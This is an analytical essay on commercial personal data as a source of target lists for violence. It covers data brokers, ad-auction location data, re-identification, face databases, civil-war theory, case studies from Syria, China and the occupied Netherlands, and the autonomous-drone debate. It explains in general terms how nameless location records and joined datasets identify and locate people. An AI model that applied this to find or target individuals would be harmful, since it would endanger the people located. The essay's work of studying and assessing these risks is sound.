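# Commercial personal data as a source of target lists for AI-enabled violence

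## What selective violence requires and what data is for sale

Selective violence targets particular people because of who they are or what they have done, while indiscriminate violence falls on whoever is present. To murder a judge at home, someone must first find the judge's name and address, which isn't necessary for bombing a market.

For most of history, attackers learned whom to target and where to find them from neighbours, informers, police files and people who followed the victim. Companies now sell some of this information. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship, hold home addresses, phone locations and guesses about religion or politics. Their customers mostly want to sell things, catch fraud or check identities. Other firms copy posts and faces from the open web. In principle, the same material could go into a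 target list, a set of records that singles out people to be harmed and gives their names or whereabouts. The evidence is uneven on how often that happens, what artificial intelligence (AI) adds, and which data rules would make such attacks harder.

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas defines selective violence more narrowly. In *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012), he calls violence selective when it targets individuals for their actions, much as law enforcement does, and indiscriminate when it targets them by a collective profile such as ethnicity, religion or place of residence. By that standard, soldiers who go door to door with a list of one religion's members commit indiscriminate violence. The broader definition counts this violence as selective, and it suits a question about data better because someone had to compile the names, whatever the grounds for targeting.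 However, Kalyvas's findings do not necessarily apply to killings based on group membership.

Attackers use information to choose, identify and locate their targets. Choosing means deciding, for example, which officials, worshippers or suspected collaborators to attack. Identifying means establishing the name or face of someone known only by a trait, a username or a photograph. Locating means finding the person, at a fixed address or on the move. Few attackers need outside data for all three. A man with a grudge against a well-known politician needs only an address. A security service that wants to punish everyone at a protest has chosen its targets and knows where they gathered, but doesn't know their names. Kalyvas (2012), in *A Theory of Selective Violence*, argues that selective violence depends on fine-grained information and that the most effective way to get it is to ask people. Commercial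 data matters to the extent that it lets attackers get this information without asking.

### The data on sale

Seven US states had passed data broker laws by July 2026, and Francis (2026), in *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage*, found that their definitions of a broker differ widely. Nevada covers only firms whose primary business is buying and selling personal data. California also covers companies that sell data about their own customers, if they collected it outside the dealings those customers intended to have with them. General Motors and T-Mobile are on California's public register. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) found that the register held 522 brokers in 2025, of which 16% collected precise location. Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026) noted that the 2026 register lists over 500 brokers, about 110 of which reported collecting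 precise location. Brokers supply this information themselves, so the figures depend on the accuracy of their answers.

Public records are the oldest data that brokers sell. Governments publish property filings, court cases and, in many US states, voter registrations, and brokers copy them in bulk. A people-search site is a broker that sells or displays profiles of named individuals, including home addresses and relatives. *Surveillance for Sale* (Chin, 2023) reports that these sites sell to anyone on the internet, typically for a low fee. Because these profiles start from a name, they are of little use for choosing targets. Their obvious use is locating a person at home, where people have less protection than at an office. The state broker laws all exempt publicly available information, and IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, noted in 2025 that people-search companies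 have long claimed that exemption for most of what they post. The exemption has limits, since California's regulator decided that year that one company's lists of a person's likely associates were inferences, and therefore personal data under the state's privacy law.

Phone location data reaches the market by two routes, the first of which is code inside apps. Developers build apps partly from ready-made components called software development kits (SDKs), some of which display advertisements or measure use. Once a user gives an app access to the phone's location, every SDK in the app has it too, because the operating system has no separate permission for SDKs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, reported in August 2026 that several advertising SDKs for Android phones share location by default. Its technologists recorded the traffic from a QR-code scanner with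 more than 50 million downloads and a speedometer with more than 10 million, and found that both sent precise coordinates to an advertising company without notifying the user. Android's "precise" location is accurate to within about 160 feet, and sometimes to within 10.

The second route is the ad auction, or real-time bidding. When somebody opens an app or web page with ad space, software sends a description of the device to many companies at once, which have a fraction of a second to bid for the space. The description typically includes a device code, the time, the name of the app, the make of phone and, if the user has location switched on, coordinates. It may also include age, gender and interests. Every bidder receives all this, even those that lose. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), a study of a surveillance product built on such data, by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab,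 estimates that these auctions send out an average European's data a few hundred times a day.

The most detailed public account of what a broker can do with losing bids is *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against a broker in Georgia. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept data from auctions it had lost, against the exchanges' rules, and gathered more than two billion device codes between January 2018 and June 2020. About 60% of its consumer data in that period came from the auctions. It sold raw location records to advertisers, analytics firms and other brokers, and also passed data on for government purposes. The FTC has since finalized its order against the company, according to Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data*. The complaint covers conduct up to 2022, but the practice apparently continued.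 Arielle Garcia, who runs an advertising watchdog, described the harvesting of auction data as "alive and well" in a June 2026 interview for the Committee to Protect Journalists' report *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*.

Location records mainly help an attacker locate targets. Enough of them reveal a pattern of life, meaning a person's regular places, times and contacts. They can also help choose targets, since a buyer can ask which phones were present at a given place on a given day. Apple's restrictions on tracking, and to a much lesser extent Google's, have reduced the supply of coordinates. When coordinates are unavailable, brokers use the phone's internet address, which identifies its city at best. The industry itself admits that much of the remaining data is wrong. Citizen Lab argues that for targeted surveillance it does not matter if 90% of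 the data is flawed, so long as the target's device is in the set. That is right for an attacker who is looking for one known phone and has some way to check the result. The argument is much weaker for a list of strangers drawn from the same data, because errors can put the wrong people on the list.

Of the data for sale, marketing segments come closest to a ready-made way to choose targets. A segment is a group of people or devices under a label, such as "Young Mothers". Some labels rest on observed facts, such as a purchase, and others are inferences. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats's report for NATO's strategic communications centre, *Data Brokers and Security*, gives the example of a broker that infers from visits to bungee-jumping pages that the visitor is a risk taker. The usual buyers are advertisers and political campaigns. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla helped clients reach pregnant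 women, Hispanic churchgoers and LGBTQ+ people, and built segments of people who had attended political rallies. According to CPJ, a 2021 catalogue from Xandr, an advertising company that Microsoft owned, included a segment named "uk_femalejournalists". The labels can be crude. Mobilewalla estimated the race of people at the 2020 protests over George Floyd's death from the places of worship their phones had visited.

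Scraped social media covers all three jobs to some degree. Scraping, the automated copying of public web pages, produces a searchable archive of posts, photographs, friendships and group memberships. Some vendors sell government and commercial customers platforms for searching it. Tangles, a product of the US company Penlink, lets a customer start from a name, phone number or username, find the matching accounts, and analyse what their owners post, whom they know and which events they attend. Citizen Lab found in leaked manuals that Tangles also draws locations from posts and photographs. Anyone with a browser can see much of this material, but the platform saves the work of collecting and linking it.

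A face database is used only to identify people. Software compares one photograph with many stored faces and suggests who is shown. Clearview AI, the best-known company in the field, has reportedly scraped billions of images from public websites and licensed access to more than 3,000 federal and state bodies in the United States, according to Chin. People who have never posted a picture may still be in such a database, because friends, employers and newspapers post pictures of them.

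### How a record without a name leads to a person

The device code in most of these location records is the advertising ID, a resettable code that lets companies link data from different apps to one phone. It contains no name, and the advertising industry long called such data anonymous, but the FTC rejects that description.

A person's movements are nearly unique. Very few people, often only one, live at a given address and work at another, so a phone's location at night and during working hours can identify its owner. The computer scientist Susan Landau has testified that four data points are often enough to single somebody out, Chin reports. Re-identification, the linking of nameless data to the person it describes, is also possible without location data. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard matched over 40% of 1,000 "anonymous" participants in a DNA study to their names by comparing the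 details they had given with public records such as voter registrations.

The other reason is that separate datasets can be joined. Suppose a weather app's records hold an advertising ID and coordinates, a dating app's records hold the same ID and the app's name, and a third company has the ID next to a phone number. Each file reveals little alone, but matching them on the ID produces a profile with a phone number, a routine and an implied sexual orientation. Some brokers advertise that they match IDs to names and street addresses, and Mobilewalla bought phone numbers already paired with IDs, according to the FTC. Brokers can also match on other identifiers. Twetman and Bergmanis-Korats describe how a home's internet address, which every device on the Wi-Fi network shares, lets a broker link a phone to a computer in the same home. A user can reset the advertising ID, which prevents matching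 on the old ID but doesn't change the home's street address or internet address.

### Who might attack, and with whose data

The evidence covers four kinds of attacker, and findings about one transfer poorly to the others. A lone individual usually has a target in mind, little money and no institutional support, so cheap and open sources matter most. After the 2025 assassination of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman, for instance, court filings described a handwritten list of people-search sites in the alleged gunman's car. A criminal group can pay more and can buy stolen records on the black market. An armed group, such as a rebel army or a militia, may control territory and have informers and defectors to question, so purchased data is one of several sources and perhaps not the best.

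States have the most ways to get this data. An intelligence agency can buy datasets outright, rent access to a vendor's platform, or use a shell company to collect data directly from ad auctions, according to Interface's *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a European policy study. US Central Command has received reports of an adversary using commercial location data to track and target American forces in the Middle East. *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (Sherman, 2026) calls this the first known activity of its kind. It is less clear how easily a hostile state can buy data openly. In California's 2026 register, 33 brokers reported selling or sharing data with "foreign actors", which include the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and any company based in those countries. Seven of the 33 then said they had filled in the form wrongly, according to EPIC's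 *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026).

States also hold data they did not buy. Commercial data is what a company offers for sale. Government-held data includes tax files, border records and population registers. Intercepted data comes from tapped calls and messages, compelled data from a legal order to a phone or internet company, and leaked data from a hack or a disloyal employee. Many well-known cases of data-driven targeting involve such non-commercial sources, which a ban on data sales would not have affected. Nor would a ban affect substitute sources, which are other routes to the same information, such as public records, informers or surveillance from a parked car.

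Personal data moves in both directions between the commercial market and illegal leaks. Hackers broke into the location broker Gravy Analytics in 2025, and data it had been selling leaked. Interface notes that datasets acquired by intelligence services can come from illegal leaks. A rule against selling data does not cover stolen copies, but a rule against collecting or keeping it would have left less to steal.

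AI could be used at every stage. A language model can help choose targets by reading far more posts and profiles than any staff could and sorting their authors by opinion or occupation. Statistical models can derive sensitive traits from data that looks innocuous. Face recognition can help identify people, and other software can compare details across accounts to assess whether they belong to the same person. To locate someone, a program can reduce thousands of coordinates to a weekly routine or recognise a landmark in the background of a photograph. Software can also take over the tedious work of cleaning, merging and checking records from analysts, which may matter as much. Joseph Cox, a journalist who has covered this trade for years, told CPJ that purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and may need cleaning before it is of use.

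## Why selective violence depends on information

The best-developed account of why attackers need information about individuals comes from research on civil wars, most of them fought before phones recorded people's movements. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, from his book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, starts with what he calls the identification problem. In a war without front lines, fighters and their helpers live among civilians and look like them, and neighbours who know who they are tend to keep quiet out of sympathy or fear. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. Rebels have the same difficulty identifying spies. Between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people to betrayal in its own ranks than to German action.

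An armed group that can't tell friend from enemy may kill more or less at random and hope to frighten everyone else. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2004) asked why so many groups do this when it often turns civilians against them. He considered gaps in the data, ignorance, resources and institutional constraints as explanations, and argued that groups use indiscriminate violence because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence. Killing opponents one by one requires informers, interrogators, files and people to check them, while burning a village requires almost none of these.

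Indiscriminate violence saves organisational effort more than money. The 2006 book quotes an American adviser in Vietnam whose province had fired half a million dollars' worth of howitzer shells at unobserved targets in a month, while its whole budget for gathering intelligence was $300.

Random killing backfires because it removes the reason to obey. If people who cooperate are as likely to die as people who don't, they will go over to whichever side can protect them. If neither side can protect them, random killing may still make them obey. In October 1941 German troops shot all 207 men of two villages in northern Greece in reprisal for a partisan attack, and men from the surrounding villages formed militias to keep the partisans out. Similar reprisals in 1943 and 1944 failed, because by then the partisans were strong enough to shelter people and to punish those who helped the Germans.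 Kalyvas therefore expects armed groups to move towards selective violence as a war goes on, provided they can find out whom to kill.

### Who talks, and where

Kalyvas sorts the sources of information into physical evidence such as photographs and captured documents, information that interrogators extract by force, and information that people volunteer. He rates physical evidence poorly because it takes technical sophistication to gather, is hard to interpret, and tends to be of limited value in contested areas. That was a fair judgement in 2006, but phone records and scraped posts belong in the same category, and whether the judgement still holds depends largely on whether they have become easier to gather and read. He also doubts that torture works well, though he concedes that hard evidence is lacking. The remaining source is denunciation, in which civilians volunteer the names of other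 civilians.

People denounce others for political reasons and, at least as often, for private ones. In one Greek village that Kalyvas studied, rebels killed the mayor, probably after he was maliciously denounced by the brother of a woman he had falsely promised to marry. Motives like these exist everywhere, so they can't explain why denunciations lead to killings in one valley and not the next. Kalyvas attributes the difference to fear of retaliation, because the victim's family can usually guess who the informer was and can denounce that person to the other side.

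Kalyvas's model has two villagers, each tied to one of the armed groups. A villager denounces a rival when the gain from the rival's death is at least the loss from his own death multiplied by the chance of retaliation. Kalyvas's simulation sets the gain at 33 and the loss at 100, so villagers denounce only when the chance of retaliation is below about one in three. That chance falls as the villager's own side gains firmer control of the area, because the victim's relatives have more trouble reaching the enemy and the enemy has more trouble acting on what they say.

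Kalyvas then divides a country at war into five zones, according to who controls them.

| Zone | Control | Denunciation | Violence Kalyvas expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government, full | Mostly false, since few dare help the rebels | None by the government; any rebel violence is indiscriminate |
| 2 | Government, predominant | To the government | Selective killing by the government |
| 3 | Equal | None | Little by either side |
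| 4 | Rebels, predominant | To the rebels | Selective killing by the rebels |
| 5 | Rebels, full | Mostly false, since few dare help the government | None by the rebels; any government violence is indiscriminate |

The third row is surprising because Kalyvas concludes that the most contested places should be fairly peaceful for civilians. Where the two sides are evenly matched, many people secretly help one or both of them, and both sides have strong reasons to kill. But nobody dares to denounce a neighbour, so neither side knows whom to kill, and killing at random would drive the population to the enemy. If he is right, civilians in these places are protected because neither side can get names.

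Selective violence can deter collaboration even when most of its victims are innocent. British intelligence concluded in 1921 that all but one of the people whom the Irish Republican Army had killed as informers had told the British nothing, but that the IRA's campaign against informers was still highly effective. Kalyvas argues that people are deterred when they believe the killers know who is collaborating. He argues that this belief can survive many mistakes if the group has local agents, those agents steer it away from blunders that everyone would notice, and collaboration is secret enough that bystanders can't tell whether a victim was guilty. Without that belief, selective killing frightens people but fails to deter them, as random killing does.

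A list that an outsider compiles from data could be as wrong as village gossip and still intimidate people, but someone working from a distance has no local agent to remove the obvious errors. Whether people believe in an attacker's methods of selecting targets matters only if the attacker wants to influence other people, and not if he simply wants a particular judge dead.

### How well the theory holds up

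Kalyvas first tested his predictions on the Greek Civil War. His later review of the field describes a second test, which used US military records of who controlled Vietnamese hamlets. The Vietcong killed selectively much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in any others, including those they controlled completely. American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled most heavily where the Vietcong had complete control. There was relatively little violence of either kind in contested hamlets.

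The cases that fit the theory badly are more useful here, because in several of them an armed group got its information without relying on neighbours willing to inform. Gonzalo Vargas found that in Barrancabermeja, a Colombian city that paramilitaries took from guerrillas, the paramilitaries killed selectively even in districts that the guerrillas nearly controlled. Most of their intelligence came from guerrilla defectors. Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found that Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled than in areas it partly held, and they attribute this to the quality of Israeli information. Rex Douglass, re-examining the Vietnam War, found that the government obtained intelligence in contested and rebel-held areas, where under the theory villagers should have been too frightened to give it.

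Kalyvas accepts the implication that a side with overwhelming resources can find out whom to kill in places it doesn't control. His map of zones therefore shows where people will talk, and an attacker with another source of information isn't limited to those places.

Another objection is statistical. Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, point out that armed groups partly choose how much territory to hold. A group that expects to be good at finding and killing collaborators can settle for partial control, while a group that expects to be bad at it has more reason to fight for the whole area. Partial control and selective killing will then appear together even if partial control does little to cause the killing. They conclude that simple regressions, including Kalyvas's own, overstate the effect of territorial control. This does not weaken the case that information matters.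 If anything, it strengthens it, because on this account the ability to identify people also influences where groups decide to fight.

### Internet access and killings in Syria

Online surveillance could help a government identify targets without relying on their neighbours for information. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) examines its use in the Syrian war, where the government controlled the network and could open or close it region by region. Gohdes reasoned that a government that leaves people online can see what they write and to whom, and so learn whom to attack. Cutting them off hampers the opposition's planning but also deprives the government of this information. She therefore expected killings to be more targeted where people have internet access than where they don't.

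To test this, Gohdes built a database of killings by the state from 2011 to 2015, the early years of the war, and used supervised text classification to separate targeted killings from untargeted ones. In this method, people label a sample of records by hand, and a program learns which features of the text go with each label and uses them to classify the rest. Such a program can pick up differences in wording between accounts of an execution and accounts of a shelling. Gohdes extended the work in her 2023 book, *Repression in the Digital Age*. According to Dabbagh's (2025) review of the book, Gohdes used an algorithm called XGBoost to classify more than 65,000 killings.

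She then compared the mix of killings across areas with different levels of internet access. Killing was more targeted in areas with higher access and more indiscriminate where access was limited. In a summary of the book for the CPH Tech Policy Brief series, Gohdes adds that digital surveillance mattered less where the regime had forces on the ground and could gather intelligence traditionally. This is probably the best evidence for her explanation. If internet access were only a sign of some other difference between places, there would be no particular reason for the pattern to fade where the government had informers and patrols.

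Control of territory is still the main difficulty. The government decided where to restrict the network, and it had the most reason to restrict it where it was losing ground or about to attack. Kalyvas's theory predicts indiscriminate violence in those same places, whether or not anyone there is online. Gohdes herself finds that the large shutdowns coincided with military offensives. Dabbagh notes that it is unclear whether shutdowns enable violence or respond to an escalation already under way, and that in Iran in 2019 violence had reportedly risen in some areas before the national shutdown took full effect.

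Gaps in reporting could also create part of the pattern. Syrians documented the war largely over the internet. When a district loses internet access, news of a death may still get out, but the details that would mark it as targeted, such as an earlier arrest or the victim's political role, are easier to lose. The program would then classify more killings as untargeted because the records contained less detail. Correcting for unrecorded deaths would not fully solve this, since the records of other deaths would still lack those details.

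The last weakness is that Gohdes measures internet access and infers surveillance from it. That inference is reasonable for Syria, where the regime used commercial spyware and detained people to get their Facebook and Twitter passwords. But people who are online also organise, publish and become well known, and a government can learn their names from a public page or a prisoner. The study supports the claim that there was more targeted killing in connected places, and makes surveillance a plausible reason. It can't show how the killers found any given victim, and none of the surveillance she describes involved data sold by a broker.

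### Surveillance and arrests in China

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) has a stronger design and studies a milder outcome. Xu starts with a dictator who does not know which citizens are dangerous, because people hide their opinions from a government that might punish them. The dictator buys general goodwill with welfare and public services, which satisfy moderates and isolate committed opponents. Once surveillance can identify those opponents, arresting them is cheaper, so Xu expects more targeted repression and less public spending.

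The test case is China's Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security began in 1998. Its first phase gave local police a database of residents with photographs, identity numbers, addresses and household members, linked to a separate list of people marked for close monitoring. Identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations fed data into the system. A local official told Xu that if a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted police in the petitioner's home area, who sent someone to stop the journey. A second phase added street cameras.

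Because counties received the system at different times, Xu could estimate its effects using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in counties that had just received the system with the change over the same years in counties that had not. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. For the first phase, Xu used county budgets from 1994 to 2007 to compare about 40 prefectures that had finished the phase by 2005 with about 280 that finished later. For the cameras, which were installed in 660 pilot counties in waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, Xu used 4,531 detentions of political prisoners between 2006 and 2017 as the outcome.

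Surveillance increased public security spending and arrests of activists, and reduced welfare and other public goods. Xu found that past political arrests did not predict which counties were chosen to pilot the cameras, and the results held in models that controlled for the previous year's repression.

Xu's study provides stronger causal evidence than the Syrian study, but it counts detentions, not deaths. Detentions were also rare, averaging about one and a half per county over twelve years, with a maximum of 256. Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing. The project combined databases, internet monitoring, identity checks and cameras, so the estimates don't separate their effects. The police compiled all of this data themselves or compelled others to provide it.

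### Population registers

The core of the Golden Shield is a population register, a government's running list of who lives where. Older, paper registers supply the clearest historical cases of administrative data being used in mass killing. They also test an area that Kalyvas largely sets aside. He exempts from his theory wars in which killers can learn all they need to know from visible identities, and a register can reveal an identity that nobody could see in the street.

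The Netherlands under German occupation is the standard example. Dutch municipalities kept a card recording each resident's religion and address. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Amsterdam officials drew a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews. Of the roughly 140,000 people the Germans classed as fully Jewish, about three-quarters died, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

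*The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), by the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson, collects cases from several countries in which population data helped governments persecute minorities. Seltzer and Anderson distinguish records about individuals from counts for small areas. Counts contain no names but can still guide a round-up, as when the US Census Bureau's block-by-block figures helped the army plan the removal of Japanese Americans in 1942. The distinction also applies to commercial data, because a firm may remove the names and still sell information about which streets a minority lives on.

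Historians disagree about how much of the Dutch death rate the register explains. Jews in Belgium and occupied France also had to register, and Belgium too had municipal population registers, although these did not record religion. Marnix Croes, in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006), found large differences in survival between places within the Netherlands, which a nationwide system can't explain. He points instead to factors such as how fiercely the local German security police hunted people in hiding. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the three countries, attribute much of the difference to the German police's freedom to organise the Dutch deportations and to how late large-scale help with hiding began.

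Both sides can be right about different stages. The register told the police who was Jewish and where they lived, which was enough to summon or collect people who were still at home. It was little help in finding those who had left, so the occupiers paid for denunciations. In 1943 a group of Dutch bounty hunters caught more than 8,000 Jews, many of them in hiding. The resistance set fire to the Amsterdam register in March of that year, but the fire destroyed only about 15% of the cards, and about half of the deportations had already taken place. The Dutch case is a good argument against recording religion in the first place, but it is weaker evidence that fewer than three-quarters of the country's Jews would have died without the cards.

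### Replacement or addition

If armed groups use indiscriminate violence because it is too hard to find out whom to kill, then making that information easier to get could save lives. An army that can name the forty rebels in a town has less reason to shell it. But the same information could also lead to killings in places where no one would have been killed without it.

Kikuta and colleagues restate Kalyvas's theory as a model in which an armed group suspects someone of passing information to the enemy and must decide whether to kill them. Killing an informer stops the leak, but if the group is mistaken, the leak continues and the group also faces the consequences of killing an innocent person. It therefore kills only when the chance that it has identified the right person is high enough. Civilians, in turn, stop helping the enemy once the chance of being caught is too high. Kikuta and colleagues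 assume that the chance of a correct identification rises with control of territory, as it did in the conflicts Kalyvas studied, but surveillance could raise that chance even where the group controls no territory.

Suppose a leak harms the group three times as much as a mistaken killing, and a civilian gains as much from helping the enemy as he would lose by dying for it. The group then spares its suspects if its chance of being right is below 25%, and kills them if it is between 25% and 50%. Above 50%, fear stops everyone from helping the enemy, so there is nobody to kill. Better information that raises the chance from 20% to 40% therefore causes deaths, and a further improvement to 60% ends them. Different assumptions would change the thresholds but not the order of these three stages. The dangerous change is a modest improvement in a poor source, and cheap, error-ridden commercial data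 may well provide it.

The statistical work doesn't settle which effect is larger. Douglass's findings from Vietnam suggest replacement, since communities that gave the government more information suffered more selective violence and less indiscriminate violence. But he also argues that the threat of random attack made people talk, in which case the two kinds of violence support each other. Gohdes's results also look like replacement, with selective killing where the network is up and indiscriminate killing where it is down. But they don't show what the government would have done in the connected districts if it had been unable to watch them, and it may have had no plan to shell them. Xu's results suggest addition. As arrests rose in Chinese counties, welfare spending fell, so activists who would otherwise have stayed free went to prison and their neighbours lost services.

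All of this concerns governments and armies, which can resort to indiscriminate violence when they lack information. Most lone attackers can't or don't want to. Someone with a grudge against a particular official would not bomb a crowd because he didn't have the official's address, and he may do nothing if he can't find him. Better information would therefore replace little indiscriminate violence by attackers of this kind.

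## Arguments about what AI would change

Acting on a long target list has usually taken many willing people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that machines could do the killing at any scale. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that small groups can make do with crude machines because they don't much mind hitting the wrong people. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that commercial AI models carry personal data from the consumer market into military targeting. Each argument gives data a different role, so each has different implications for data rules.

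### Autonomy and scale

Russell's short film *Slaughterbots* premiered in November 2017 at UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In the film, an arms company's chief executive shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises a person's face, flies to them and kills them. Unknown attackers later use such drones against members of the US Congress and against university students in several countries. The Future of Life Institute, which wants autonomous weapons banned, paid for the film.

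The argument behind the film is that autonomous weapons would let someone kill many people without needing many people to do it. Russell told Crowder (2017) in an interview that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software can repeat its work as often as needed, and "it's the same with death". An attacker would only have to buy more weapons, rather than recruit, train and trust more human killers or pilots. In a 2022 essay, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell called the end point "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". Unlike a nuclear bomb, which destroys a city, a swarm could kill the members of one ethnic or religious group and leave everything else standing. It could also go from ten victims to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold.

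Russell came to think that such weapons don't need to be accurate to be dangerous, and that the long diplomatic argument over whether they could tell soldiers from civilians had missed this. He told Crowder that even 50% reliability would be enough for an attacker, who can always send more.

Russell qualifies the claim by saying that anyone making a few dozen of these weapons may as well have people pilot them, and that autonomy becomes necessary only at around tens of thousands. His argument therefore has little bearing on a lone attacker with one victim in mind.

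An autonomous weapon that searches for a particular face needs an image of that face and some idea of where to look, a requirement the film leaves in the background. Autonomy would spare an attacker the work of killing thousands of people, but someone would still have to identify them. Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, based partly on an interview with Russell, imagines China sending drones to the home addresses of US federal employees, using personnel files on 22.1 million people that it obtained by breaching a government agency. Rules on data brokers would not have stopped China from getting these files, because they came from a government. The imagined drones also attack whoever leaves the house first, who may not be the person in the file.

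### Scharre's objections and the wars since

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, answered the film a month later. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called it effective propaganda and a failure as an argument. As quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), Scharre attributed four assumptions to the film:

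- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No defence against them works.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". But he accepted that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was already too common to stop.

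Russell and three colleagues published a point-by-point reply. Scharre (2018) closed the exchange in IEEE Spectrum with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He wrote that people can look at the same technology and disagree about its future, and that this disagreement had as much to do with sociology, politics and how institutions react as with engineering. Nearly nine years of drone warfare have since tested how institutions react.

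Russell told Breaking Defense that a working prototype was already possible, but that swarms would become as easy to get as assault rifles only if they could be mass-produced openly and legally. He wanted a treaty to prevent that, as the chemical weapons treaty keeps large quantities of those weapons off the market. The latest talks ended in frustration, according to the title of the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

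Small armed drones are now mass-produced. Ukraine's president says the country makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Deliveries rose almost 3.7 times compared with the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). A former Ukrainian defence minister says drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

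These figures count against Scharre's scepticism about mass production, though Ukraine builds drones to fight an army, not to massacre civilians. If people still fly most of the drones, the figures also count against Russell, who thought human pilots would be unworkable beyond tens of thousands. Sources disagree about how many of the drones are autonomous. Fishman describes autonomous force in Ukraine as "still a work in progress", while Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* treats autonomous weapons as a regular feature of the war and mentions early reports of a drone that locks on to soldiers' faces. A state with an army can probably train very large numbers of pilots, but a terrorist group can't, so Russell's point about labour still holds for the attackers in his film.

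Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure, while Scharre called the film's picture of helplessness a farce and listed jamming, nets and other drones among the remedies. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) supports Scharre by describing how Ukraine developed interceptor drones as Russia escalated its air attacks. But drones evidently still get through often, since they are responsible for 95% of strikes. Civilians also have much less protection than armies. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for the Lowy Institute in Australia, points out that each defensive system covers a small area and needs constant monitoring, and that no single system stops every kind of drone. Russell had similarly argued that defensive swarms would have to wait almost everywhere that someone might attack. People on a target list are especially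 hard to protect with such systems because they live at ordinary addresses all over a country.

Armed groups did not have to steal military-grade weapons, because commercial drones were good enough. The conflict monitor ACLED counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks within five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) attribute the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial components and openly shared knowledge, among other factors. Governments may well be able to guard their own arsenals, as Scharre expected, but that has done little to keep drones away from these groups.

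Coordination has improved more slowly. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) traces the progress of JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel. In its first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, JNIM dropped two bombs that failed to explode. By April 2026 it was flying attack drones in a joint assault with separatists on Mali's army and its Russian allies. The separatists' spokesman says Ukrainians trained them in a 30-day course, while Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups. JNIM carried out 187 drone attacks in a little over three years, or about five a month. So far, drone attacks have matched Scharre's 2018 prediction that they would become more frequent, larger and more autonomous without reaching the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

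Few of these attacks were aimed at particular people. The Sahel groups mostly struck military targets. The Guardian reports that drone attacks in Colombia rose from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025 and mostly hit police, army patrols and rival groups. Paterson and Khalil list attempts to kill Venezuela's president in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister in 2021, but finding a head of government doesn't require a data broker. The site Metaculus asked forecasters whether an autonomous assassination would take place by 2025, and Founders Pledge notes that the answer was no. Forecasters there now see a 75% chance that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside war before 2035. The weapons in Russell's scenario have developed much further than the selection of victims. That may be because long lists of targets are hard to compile, or because the groups with drones are fighting soldiers and have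 little interest in such lists.

### Attackers who accept mistakes

Fishman is concerned with smaller attacks than Russell is. He led Facebook's work against terrorist and other dangerous organisations, and he discloses a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers. He notes that anyone might hesitate to use an autonomous weapon because it may pick the wrong target, because an expensive system may fail, and because killing the wrong people has political and moral consequences. Fishman argues that all these reasons restrain states more than terrorists, who often attack undefended civilians with cheap weapons and can gain from a mediocre result.

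If so, terrorists don't need the best models. Free models that anyone can download and run on modest equipment could sort people by crude visible traits such as clothing or skin tone. Such sorting would not satisfy most armies, but Fishman thinks it would be enough for terrorists of several ideologies. Developers can watch for misuse of closed models, but not of a model running on an attacker's own computer. Fishman expects attacks of this kind within the next few years.

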